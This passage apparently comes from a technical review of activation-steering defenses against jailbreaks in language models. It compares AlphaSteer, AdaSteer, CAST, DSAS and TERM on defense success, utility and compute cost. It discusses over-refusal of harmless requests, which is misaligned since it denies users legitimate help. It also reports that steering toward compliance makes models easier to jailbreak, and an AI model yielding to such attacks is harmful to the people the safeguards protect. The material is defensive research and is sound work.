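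Sheng and colleagues tested the same three models, using PAIR instead of the translation attack. The table gives the average DSR in percent, with a utility score in brackets. Utility is the average of the XSTest compliance rate, the AlpacaEval win rate and the scores on two mathematics tests.

| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 (67.1) | 20.57 (77.6) | 24.69 (63.8) |
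| AlphaSteer | 91.93 (67.3) | 97.29 (75.9) | 98.20 (62.4) |
| Refusal vector always on | 100.00 (29.1) | 100.00 (19.7) | 99.37 (2.4) |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.94 (64.0) | 47.09 (63.9) | 43.94 (53.4) |
| Surgical | 82.83 (59.3) | 80.31 (53.5) | 42.06 (59.2) |
| CAST | 80.57 (30.2) | 67.31 (30.1) | 72.97 (25.3) |
| Circuit breakers | 84.42 (43.6) | 86.57 (33.9) | 70.14 (58.4) |

AlphaSteer is most usefully compared with keeping the refusal vector always on, because both use the same vector. Making the strength depend on the prompt preserved nearly all of the utility and lowered DSR by at most about 8 points. Most of that drop came from cipher attacks on Llama, where AlphaSteer stopped 63% and the always-on vector stopped all of them.

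CAST's low utility is partly due to scores of zero on both mathematics tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues examined its gate in Llama and found that mathematics problems mostly fell in the range that triggers a refusal. This is a serious failure, but it may be due more to the threshold they used than to a weakness of gates in general. Adding mathematics to the harmless examples used to set the threshold might have prevented it.

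The AlphaSteer paper does not test AdaSteer. It groups AdaSteer with methods that apply one vector to every prompt, overlooking that AdaSteer varies the vector's strength. The scores in the two papers can't replace a direct comparison because their baselines differ too much. Both papers used requests from AdvBench, the same Qwen model and GPT-4o as judge, yet the undefended model stopped 88% of GCG attacks in AdaSteer's tests and 22% in AlphaSteer's. For AutoDAN, the figures were 47% and 2%. AlphaSteer's higher DSR on Qwen is therefore not evidence that it is the better defense.

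An operator still has to choose the overall strength α, and how well the defense works against some attacks depends heavily on that choice. FlipAttack changes the order of characters or words in a request. On Llama, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of prompts from one version of this attack at α = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at the default of 0.5.

Sheng and colleagues also replaced the linear fit with a small neural network. The average DSR on Llama rose slightly to 93.43%, but utility fell from 67.3 to 56.1. They attribute this fall to overfitting.

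### What the null-space guarantee covers

The proof that AlphaSteer leaves harmless prompts unchanged covers only the sampled states and their weighted sums. If b₁ and b₂ are sampled states, then Mb₁ = Mb₂ = 0, so M also gives zero for 3b₁ − 2b₂ or any other weighted sum. The proof doesn't cover a harmless state with a component outside the space of these sums, like (5, 1) in the example. It depends only on where a state lies, so AlphaSteer also leaves unchanged any attack whose hidden state is inside that space.

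In practice, the protection is only approximate, even for the sampled prompts. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, including everyday instructions and mathematics problems. Few directions are likely to be completely unused across that many prompts, so the researchers treat the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. In Llama, this protects about 1,638 of the 4,096 directions. A sampled harmless state can still extend slightly along the unprotected directions and get a small edit.

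The 60% setting determines how much of the space is available for steering:

| Share of eigenvalues treated as zero | Average DSR on Llama | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.80 | 67.40 |
| 30% | 92.37 | 67.30 |
| 60% | 91.93 | 67.30 |
| 90% | 97.91 | 63.42 |
| 99% | 98.80 | 42.07 |

There is a wide range in which the choice hardly matters. At 99%, the method protects only about 41 directions, and utility drops sharply.

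To check how well the sample covers new harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues measured the share of each test state's squared length that lies inside the protected space. The averages for Llama's layers ranged from 0.959 to 0.993. These are high, but at 0.959 the part outside the space is still about 20% as long as the whole state (√0.041 ≈ 0.20). Whether that part causes a problem depends on how far it extends along w.

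Coverage can extend to topics missing from the sample. When the researchers removed all the mathematics problems, the score on GSM8K stayed at 84% for Llama and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen. Reducing the sample to 3,000 prompts had a much larger effect, lowering Llama's utility from 67.30 to 52.85 and its compliance rate on XSTest from 91.2% to 58%. The amount and variety of harmless data therefore matter at least as much as the null-space calculation.

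Harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks are the most likely to expose gaps in coverage. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested AlphaSteer and AdaSteer on such prompts. An operator whose users often ask questions like these, for example in computer security, would need to include many of them in the harmless sample.

### A separate strength for each token

A long prompt can contain both harmless and harmful passages, and an answer can turn harmful partway through. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore compute a strength for every token at every edited layer. Their method, DSAS, can control almost any existing edit:

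h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

Here T(h) is the state after the full edit, and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. If the full edit adds αv, the formula simplifies to h′ = h + g(h)αv. With α = 2, the edit adds 0.2v to a token with g = 0.1 and 1.8v to one with g = 0.9.

To learn g, the researchers average the token states of each training sentence and fit a logistic classifier that separates unwanted sentences from neutral ones. They first reduce the states to five principal components, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily overfit a small sample. They train on whole sentences because the individual tokens have no labels, but apply the classifier to single tokens.

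The classifier finds the relevant words only roughly, but well enough to concentrate the edit on them. In a set of toxic internet comments where people had marked the toxic passages, it ranked a toxic token above a harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, then gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest with two sons. Under ordinary steering, the model continued with programming instructions, while with DSAS it continued the story. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model with DSAS avoided the fruit but wrote nonsense about numbered files, so the edit can still ruin the output on prompts where it is meant to apply.

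### DSAS against AlphaSteer

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the methods on toxic language rather than jailbreaks. The table gives the toxicity of the models' answers in percent. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. CAA is the fixed difference-in-means edit used as a baseline for CC-Delta.

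| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |

DSAS improved CAA on every model and beat AlphaSteer by about 3 to 7 points. AlphaSteer did worse than plain CAA on two of the three models, even though it was designed to improve on fixed vectors.

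The size of the training sets probably explains much of this. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used sets of 32 sentences, whereas Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts and found that even 3,000 were too few. A few dozen harmless states can span only a few dozen directions, so the null-space constraint protects little. The comparison is good evidence that DSAS works better when data are scarce, but it doesn't show which method works better with AlphaSteer's usual data or against jailbreaks.

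Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues offer a related explanation, that AlphaSteer's large matrix has too many parameters for so little data. The matrix has fewer free parameters than entries, because r is fixed and the fit determines only w. But w still has one entry for each dimension of the hidden state, while each DSAS classifier has only five weights and a constant.

### Strength without a refusal vector

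A more recent defense adjusts the strength during generation without using a steering vector. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, monitor how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens at one layer. They measure this spread at the end of the prompt and compare it with the spread as the model writes. A lasting increase raises a control value C, which stays between 0 and 1. The edit then rescales the layer's own update u for the most recent tokens:

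h′ = h + ωu

ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

In this equation, h is the state before the layer and β sets the sensitivity. When C is 0, ω is 1 and the layer works normally. When ω is 0, the layer contributes nothing to those tokens, as in Kadali and Papalexakis's layer bypass. A negative ω reverses the update. With β = 2, for example, a C of 0.25 would halve the update and a C of 0.75 would subtract half of it.

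TERM needs no examples of refusals or jailbreaks to compute a direction, which avoids having to find one that suits every attack. However, Dang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless answers can also produce a lasting increase in how widely attention is spread, so they subtract a small margin to reduce unnecessary edits. They report an average DSR of at least 97% against seven attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with fewer false refusals than the defenses they compared it with.

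## What the edits cost on harmless requests

Pushing a model toward refusal can make it refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. Its answers can get worse even when it doesn't refuse. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3-mini, the model's exam scores fell sharply, although none of its exam answers was a refusal. Few tests detect both kinds of damage, so a defense can appear to do almost no harm on one test and severe harm on another.

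### Why small edits should be cheap

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) worked out how fast safety should rise and helpfulness should fall as an edit grows. Their steering vectors have length 1 and are applied with strength r. They score behavior by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which ranges from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness by P, the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the behavior.

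The first theorem gives a lower limit for behavior:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the score without an edit, λ converts r into a change in the final hidden state, and Δ measures how well that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary separates the two kinds of answers in the final layer and that the edit pushes the hidden state across it. Because tanh is nearly a straight line in the middle of its range, behavior there improves roughly in proportion to the edit's strength.

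The second theorem gives an upper limit for helpfulness. Apart from a constant factor that loosens it, the limit is

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + c²r²/2))

where P₀ is the probability without an edit and c measures how much noise the edit adds. The theorem assumes that, on unrelated questions, the edit changes the scores of the likely answers at random. It holds with a probability of about 80% if ten tokens account for most of the model's probability.

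The square arises because random changes mostly cancel. Suppose noise raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.1 and lowers the score of another, equally likely one by 0.1. A model turns scores into probabilities with the exponential function, so the first answer's weight grows by 10.5% and the second's shrinks by 9.5%. Their combined weight grows by only 0.5%. If the changes are ten times as large, it grows by 54%, about a hundred times as much.

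The next table uses B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8, Δλ = 1 and c = 0.4, all within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated.

| Strength r | Behavior score, at least | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Most of the improvement in behavior comes early, while the loss of helpfulness is still small. Beyond a strength r of about 2.5, a stronger edit reduces helpfulness and barely improves behavior. Experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version roughly followed this pattern. At r = 2.5, the behavior score had changed sign and MMLU scores had fallen only moderately. Programming scores also fell slowly at first and then faster.

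The second theorem sets an upper limit on helpfulness, which shows that strong edits must make the model less helpful. Helpfulness could still fall well below that limit under weak edits, so experiments are needed to show whether weak edits reduce it only a little.

The theory is also less encouraging for jailbreaks than for ordinary bad behavior. A successful jailbreak starts with B₀ close to −1, where tanh is almost flat. If B₀ is −0.98 in the example, a strength of 1 guarantees only −0.86, and a strength of 2.5 guarantees 0.20, so the defender needs an edit large enough to do noticeable damage.

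The theory has a bigger gap for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The noise assumption covers questions unrelated to safety, such as those about medical genetics. But a question about how poisons work is related to safety, so a push toward refusal will affect it systematically. False refusals of such questions could rise as fast as correct refusals, even when the push is small.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that the side effects are random. Across 67 behaviors in three open-weight models, steering one behavior changed others in predictable ways. Sometimes steering toward behavior A strengthened behavior B, while steering toward B weakened A. The similarity of the steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so a refusal vector could still change another behavior even if the two behaviors' vectors were nearly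 at right angles.

### Harmless neighbors of real failures

*PatchBench* tests the requests that the noise assumption leaves out. Canesse and colleagues gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed duplicates and vague or malformed prompts, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open-weight models. The WildGuard classifier (not the prompt collection of the same name) identified 6,380 harmful answers. A judge model ranked each model's harmful answers by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50.

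The result is 400 confirmed failures, all concerning weapons, cyberattacks, or crime, fraud and abuse. Some are undisguised questions that the model answered. Each failure is tied to one model, so an edit always has a failure to repair.

For each failure, another language model wrote 29 related prompts:

- Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, three changes of punctuation, three of spelling or grammar, and one with upper and lower case swapped.
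- Five are harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, including any list of multiple-choice answers.
- Five are harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words.

The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbors that the model does not refuse. If an edited model refuses 17 of the harmful prompts and 3 of the harmless ones, its HNCS is 85 and its BNPS is 70.

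Both scores count only refusals, so an incoherent answer to a harmless question still counts as preserved. WildGuard's labels matched the majority of three human readers on 92.6% of 202 answers. It missed refusals more often than it mislabeled other answers as refusals, so the true BNPS values are probably a little lower than the published ones.

Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, CAST and AST, which adds CAST's refusal vector to every prompt. They ran the main test on four models and added Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, in the appendix. Each cell gives the HNCS, then the BNPS.

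| Model | No edit | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
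| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 |

Qwen2.5 3B with AlphaSteer had the best balance, refusing 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answering 94.2% of the harmless ones. Gemma with AdaSteer also did fairly well, refusing 87.6% and answering 86.7%. On Mistral, both methods preserved answers to about 96% of harmless neighbors but let roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts through. On Llama 3.1 8B, every method lost at least 23 points of BNPS.

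AST is not selective. On Gemma, it raised the HNCS by 69 points and lowered the BNPS by 70, so the edited model separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than the original did.

The methods rank differently on Llama 4 Scout. AlphaSteer refused the most harmful prompts and preserved the fewest harmless ones, while AST, the least selective method on the four smaller models, preserved 94.5%. A gentler setting probably explains AST's result, since AST also corrected far fewer failures on Scout than on the other models. The losses therefore persist in a larger model, but one such model isn't enough to determine how they change with size.

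The way Canesse and colleagues chose the settings may make all the methods appear to cause more false refusals than they need to. They chose most of the settings by the average success rate on four groups of held-out prompts, two harmful and two harmless. In this average, one more false refusal per hundred harmless prompts cancels out one more correct refusal per hundred harmful ones. An operator who receives far more harmless requests than attacks would probably choose weaker edits and accept a lower HNCS.

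### A small MMLU loss with many false refusals

Canesse and colleagues also measured MMLU before and after each edit. CAST barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's score, which went from 68.28% to 68.21%. But the model's BNPS fell from 97.1 to 70.8, which means its refusals of harmless neighbors rose tenfold, from 2.9% to 29.2%.

Comparing CAST with AST suggests why. Both methods add the same vector at the same strength, and they differ mainly in CAST's gate. With AST, which has no gate, the model lost 6.20 points on MMLU and 49.3 points of BNPS. With CAST, it lost about 1% and 53% as much. If the edit does similar damage whenever the gate opens, the gate opened for about 1% of the MMLU questions and about half of the harmless neighbors, which makes MMLU a poor test of a gated defense.

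This result doesn't depend on which language model wrote the neighbors. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new set, CAST's BNPS on Llama 3.1 8B was even lower, at 60.6. The methods ranked in the same order by average score, though individual scores moved by up to about 10 points.

MMLU can also reveal damage that the BNPS misses. On Mistral, AdaSteer lowered the BNPS by only 3.2 points but MMLU by 11.85, and AlphaSteer lowered them by 3.4 and 10.29. Canesse and colleagues fitted both methods on everyday instructions from Alpaca and on COCONOT, a collection about when models should decline a request. AlphaSteer protects only the kinds of harmless prompts it was fitted on, so it may not have protected MMLU's exam questions, which were preceded by five worked examples.

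Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also fail for different reasons. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer refused few prompts because of alarming words but many because of their structure. CAST's losses were also larger for structure than for words on Llama, but the reverse was true on Gemma. An operator who tests only harmless questions that contain dangerous words would miss much of the damage on Llama.

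### AdaSteer's 97.85% and 65.3%

In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, AdaSteer on Llama 3.1 8B fully answered 97.3% of XSTest prompts and 98.4% of OKTest prompts. In *PatchBench*, AdaSteer on the same model answered only 65.3% of the harmless neighbors.

Differences in scoring can't explain the gap, because Zhao and colleagues counted only full compliance, a stricter standard than the absence of a refusal. The *PatchBench* prompts were also no harder for the unedited model, which answered 97.1% of them, compared with 94.40% of those in XSTest and OKTest.

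The harmless prompts differ in how closely they resemble the requests the edit must block. XSTest contains 250 safe questions in ten categories, and OKTest contains 300 safe questions with harmful or sensitive words in them. Both test whether a model wrongly refuses questions like the one about killing a Python process. A *PatchBench* neighbor is a harmless rewriting of a specific request that the edited model should refuse, and half of the neighbors keep that request's structure. The edit therefore has to distinguish between prompts whose differences are much smaller than a change in general tone.

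The fitting data differed too. Zhao and colleagues computed AdaSteer's directions using 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench and adjusted its settings using others from the same collection, which prepared it well for XSTest and OKTest. Canesse and colleagues computed the directions from other harmless data, but included harmless neighbors among the prompts they used to choose the settings.

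Their refitted version of AdaSteer's linear rule for the refusal strength also looks odd. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published slope is about −0.0006 and the constant is 106.3. With positions like those in the original tests, which averaged between −75 and −26, the rule would give about 106 for every prompt, and the upper limit would cap them all at the same strength. Unless the positions had a very different scale, the refitted AdaSteer hardly adapted its push toward refusal to each prompt. The 65.3% may therefore reflect the difficulty of fitting AdaSteer more than its design.

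### What each measure misses

In Sheng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, three edits each look acceptable on at least one measure and bad on another. All figures are percentages.

| Edit | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81 | 45 |
| Surgical | 62.0 | 47.0 | 80 | 48 |
| CAST | 90.0 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal vector always on | 4.0 | 10.4 | 65 | 37 |
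| AlphaSteer | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 | 46 |

Surgical left 38% of XSTest prompts unanswered, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell by only 3 points. The win rate did not reflect most of the over-refusal because AlpacaEval's everyday instructions seldom sound dangerous.

Over-refusal collections have the opposite weakness. The model edited with CAST answered nearly as many XSTest prompts as the unedited model but failed every mathematics problem. XSTest contains no mathematics, and its scoring counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even a wrong one, so an edit that made answers less accurate without causing refusals would pass. AdaSteer's results suggest that a good score on one of these collections may not carry over to harmless requests that resemble attacks in other ways.

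Knowledge and mathematics tests can fail to reveal severe over-refusal. With the refusal vector always on, the model answered 4% of XSTest prompts but still solved 65% of GSM8K problems. These tests can also fail to reveal a decline in instruction following. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, CC-Delta made instruction following worse, but MMLU scores largely did not reflect this.

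The same problem affects defenses that don't edit hidden states. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) uses the model's attention heads to estimate how risky a prompt is, then raises the probability of refusal words in the output. With the paper's chosen thresholds, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.44% on MMLU, the same as without the defense. However, lowering the threshold at which the defense starts to act from 0.4 to 0.15 raised false refusals from 14 to 47 on XSTest and from 62 to 95 on OKTest. Few MMLU questions should reach either threshold, so MMLU scores would hardly help an operator choose between them.

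*PatchBench* includes harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, which the other tests mostly leave out, but its harmless score does not measure answer quality. A defender needs at least one test with such requests and one of answer quality on tasks that the service performs.

### Steering against over-refusal

An operator can also steer the other way, to make a model that refuses too much more willing to answer. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied whether such edits change only what they are meant to change, which they call specificity. They distinguish three forms of it:

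- General specificity means that fluency, knowledge and mathematics stay intact.
- Control specificity means that the model still refuses plain harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that it still refuses them when a jailbreak comes first.

The researchers tested five ways of computing the edit on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the edits reduced over-refusal, and the models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plain harmful requests. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The researchers had designed each edit to preserve refusals of harmful requests, but the examples they used contained no jailbreaks.

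They attribute this to jailbreaks moving the hidden state of a harmful request toward the region where harmless requests lie. They plotted hidden states from one layer of Qwen2.5 7B and found the jailbreaks much closer to the harmless requests than the plain harmful ones were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will do so for both jailbreaks and harmless requests. Similarly, an edit toward refusal can make the model refuse harmless requests that lie near the jailbreaks.

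An edit can make a model easier to jailbreak even when it isn't aimed at refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward compliance or toward answers in JSON, a standard data format. They computed both vectors from harmless data and assumed an attacker who could not see or change the edit. Both kinds of steering did what a developer would want, but they also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, especially those that revise the prompt after each attempt. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the first few tokens of the answer, because steering toward a helpful opening or JSON's opening bracket makes the answer less likely to begin with a refusal.

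This is a risk for defenses that, like AdaSteer, use a compliance push to protect harmless requests. When Zhao and colleagues removed AdaSteer's refusal vector and kept only the compliance vector, Qwen2.5 7B stopped 25% of AIM attacks, down from 92% with no edit. Llama 3.1 8B stopped 22% of attacks in rarely used languages, down from 67%. Some other attacks became less successful, because the rule can also reverse the compliance push when a prompt looks harmful. With both vectors in place, AdaSteer stopped every AIM attack on Qwen and every attack in rarely used languages on Llama, so the refusal vector more than made up for the loss on the tested attacks.

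## What the edits cost in time and computation

An edit that leaves harmless answers intact can still increase the time or computation needed to produce them. This overhead has four parts: preparing the vectors and settings, checking each prompt, editing the hidden states, and any change in answer length. A defender prepares once per model, but the other three parts recur with every request.

Two measures help to tell the recurring costs apart. Time to first token is how long a user waits for the answer to begin, and the model spends most of that time reading the prompt. Time per output token is the average gap between later tokens. Together they give

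total time = time to first token + (answer tokens − 1) × time per output token

Suppose the first token takes 0.3 seconds and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. An answer of 201 tokens then takes 4.3 seconds. A defense that processes the prompt twice raises the total to 4.6 seconds, only 7% more, but doubles the wait for the first token to 0.6 seconds.

Most gates don't need a second pass over the prompt. CAST checks the prompt while the model processes it and adds the refusal vector only in later passes. AdaSteer sets its steering strengths from the last prompt token at chosen layers, then edits every token at every layer. If that description is literal, AdaSteer needs a second pass, because the early layers have already run by the time the strengths are known. REINS also delays the first token, because it drafts an unsteered opening before starting the real answer.

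### Counting operations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on detecting jailbreaks, uses the common rule of thumb that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. The table compares this with the extra work for each edited token, assuming 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 entries.

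| Extra step | Operations per token | Share of 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector at all 32 layers | 32 × 4,096 ≈ 131,000 | 0.0008% |
| Multiply the state by a full matrix at one layer | 2 × 4,096² ≈ 34 million | 0.2% |
| Run an SAE with 65,536 features at one layer | 4 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 1.1 billion | 6.7% |

These figures are for a defender who has already multiplied the vector by its strength, and for an SAE that encodes and decodes once, computing every feature in full. They exclude the extra attention computation in long conversations.

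Applying full matrices at all 32 layers would take as much computation as running the SAE. AlphaSteer can avoid this because its edit is always a multiple of one refusal vector, so each layer needs only about 16,000 operations. CC-Delta avoids running its SAE by computing a single vector in advance, which REINS can't do.

### Operations and milliseconds

Operation counts are a poor guide to the actual delay. For CC-Delta on Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE of about 131,000 features, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba et al.) reports 2.221 milliseconds per token for the full SAE and 0.076 for the precomputed vector. The SAE takes about half a million times as many operations but only 29 times as long, presumably because a GPU needs a fixed minimum time to start any operation, however small.

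The factor of 29 compares two versions of the edit, so the model itself does not run 29 times slower. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, the SAE would add about 11% to that time and the vector 0.4%. But if adding a vector took 0.076 milliseconds at each of 32 layers, the total would be 2.4 milliseconds, slightly more than running the SAE at one layer. Software that combines these small steps could save much of that time.

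*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed complete outputs from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over multiple steps instead of writing one token after another. SAE steering increased generation time by 5% to 51%, while adding a vector increased it very little. The largest slowdown came in a model with few, fast steps and SAEs at four layers. The same edit can therefore cause a larger percentage slowdown on a faster system.

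### Preparation and retuning

Shen and colleagues needed 54 seconds to prepare Jailbreak Antidote for Llama 3 8B on one A100, a data-center GPU, and 5 minutes and 13 seconds for Llama 3 70B on two. Both times are very short compared with fine-tuning, but they can't include a full search for the steering strength, because trying 20 strengths on all 1,000 attack prompts and 805 AlpacaEval instructions would mean generating 36,100 answers.

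An operator has to repeat the search for each new model, because the directions, layers and strengths don't carry over. Zhao and colleagues, for example, chose AdaSteer's layers for each model by looking at where harmful and harmless prompts fell, then ran a grid search over the settings. For a company that updates its models often, this search would probably take more time and computation than calculating the vectors.

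### Runtime per query

Shen and colleagues also measured the average time per query, and Jailbreak Antidote was the fastest defense on every model they tested. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmoothLLM were much slower because they process several altered copies of each prompt. Five copies need roughly five times the computation, although a server can run them in parallel to reduce the delay.

The Jailbreak Antidote paper compares defenses independently of hardware by counting defense tokens, the tokens a defense uses internally and does not show to the user. Jailbreak Antidote needs none, while SmoothLLM and SemanticSmoothLLM need many. This count is useful for comparing prompt-based defenses, but it excludes the computation needed to edit activations, so a defense that ran a large SAE at every layer would also score zero.

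On attack prompts, Jailbreak Antidote took 0.79 to 0.98 times as long as the undefended model. Shen and colleagues attribute the reduction to shorter responses, since a refusal usually takes fewer tokens than a harmful answer. The edit itself doesn't make the model compute faster.

Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and an answer has 400, and the undefended model refuses half of all attacks and takes 20 milliseconds per token. Ignoring the time to read the prompt, it averages 4.4 seconds per response. With a defense that raises the refusal rate to 90% but makes each token take 10% longer, the average falls to 1.7 seconds. The defended model appears more than twice as fast because more of its responses are short refusals, even though it generates each token more slowly.

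The results for individual models fit this explanation. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-mini gained the least in DSR, and their runtimes fell by only 2% and 6%. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2 72B gained at least 30 points, and their runtimes fell by 14% to 21%. This comparison omits Gemma 2 2B because its published DSR may be a copying error. AlpacaEval, where refusals should be rare, gives a better estimate of what ordinary users would notice. On that benchmark, the edited models took 0.97 to 1.04 times as long as the originals.

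Zhao and colleagues measured total inference time relative to the original model, using batches of 64 prompts on one A100. They found that AdaSteer combined a high defense success rate with a modest increase in time. But some of the other defenses could not process prompts in batches, and it is unclear whether the original model was also run without batches for those comparisons. If it was run in batches, the ratios for those defenses also include the large slowdown from processing prompts one at a time. A second pass over the prompt might also barely change a batch's total time, because generating the answers takes most of it.

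### Compared with a safety reminder

Adding little computation is a weak argument for steering if a simple instruction also adds little. With a 100-token safety reminder before the conversation, attention has to process 100 more tokens at every layer for each answer token. In the example model, this takes about 52 million operations, which is 400 times as many as adding a vector at every layer but still only 0.3% of the total. The model also has to process the reminder itself, though a server can store the result and reuse it.

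In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) makes a similar argument and objects to vague claims that steering is efficient. Building steering into a serving system also takes extra work, while almost any system accepts a longer prompt. This matters here because Self-Reminder, which works by adding to the prompt, was safer than CC-Delta on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Many users on one model

A commercial server processes many requests together. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) measured about 109 tokens per second in total from a server handling ten simultaneous requests, but only 11 to 15 for each user. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes continuous batching, in which requests can join or leave the group after every token.

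Giving up batching and optimized serving software would slow generation far more than any edit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that batches of 32 in Hugging Face software produced 27.1 times as many tokens per second as single requests. Switching to vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, multiplied this by another 20.5. The gains depend on the workload. Shen and colleagues timed their defense in Hugging Face's Transformers library, so their ratios may not hold on a production server.

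Standard vLLM does not let operators read or change hidden states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that lets them do both, and set the steering vector, layers and strength for each request. The plug-in keeps vLLM's CUDA graphs, which record sequences of GPU operations so that each operation takes less time to start. Ko and colleagues report a small slowdown during generation, but warn that changing too many states can make the engine much less usable. They call the plug-in a developer kit, and their steering example is about following instructions, so the paper is not evidence of a deployed jailbreak defense.

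Different users' requests in the same batch may need different steering strengths, so the server has to track which tokens belong to which request. *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in developed by Alan Cooney and hosted in the UK government's code repository, does this by reading vLLM's record of where each request begins. Layer bypass works less well with batching, because if one prompt should skip a layer, the server still has to run that layer for the 63 others that need it.

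### Cached prompts

Servers also save time by storing the two vectors, called a key and a value, that attention computes for each token in each layer. They can then process later tokens without recomputing these vectors. If two requests begin with the same system prompt, the server can reuse the prompt's keys and values and start the second answer sooner, as *PTStore (Prefix Tensor Store)* (2026) explains.

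Sharing also saves memory. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) calculated how many requests of 4,096 tokens could fit alongside Llama 3.1 8B on a small GPU. The limit was 15 without sharing and 139 with it, if 90% of each prompt was the same across requests.

vLLM recognizes a reusable passage by a hash, a short code computed from its tokens. An edit changes the hidden states, and with them the keys and values of later layers, but leaves the tokens and the hash unchanged. The server could therefore give a harmless request a system prompt that it had processed with strong steering, or give an attack one that it had processed without any. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of error in systems that delete or move stored entries.

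Adding the edit's settings to the hash would prevent this, but how much sharing remains depends on the defense:

- An edit that is always on, with one fixed strength, can share everything.
- Jailbreak Antidote edits only the last prompt token, so requests can still share the system prompt before it.
- AdaSteer edits every token with a strength that depends on the whole prompt, so two requests with the same system prompt would usually need separate copies.

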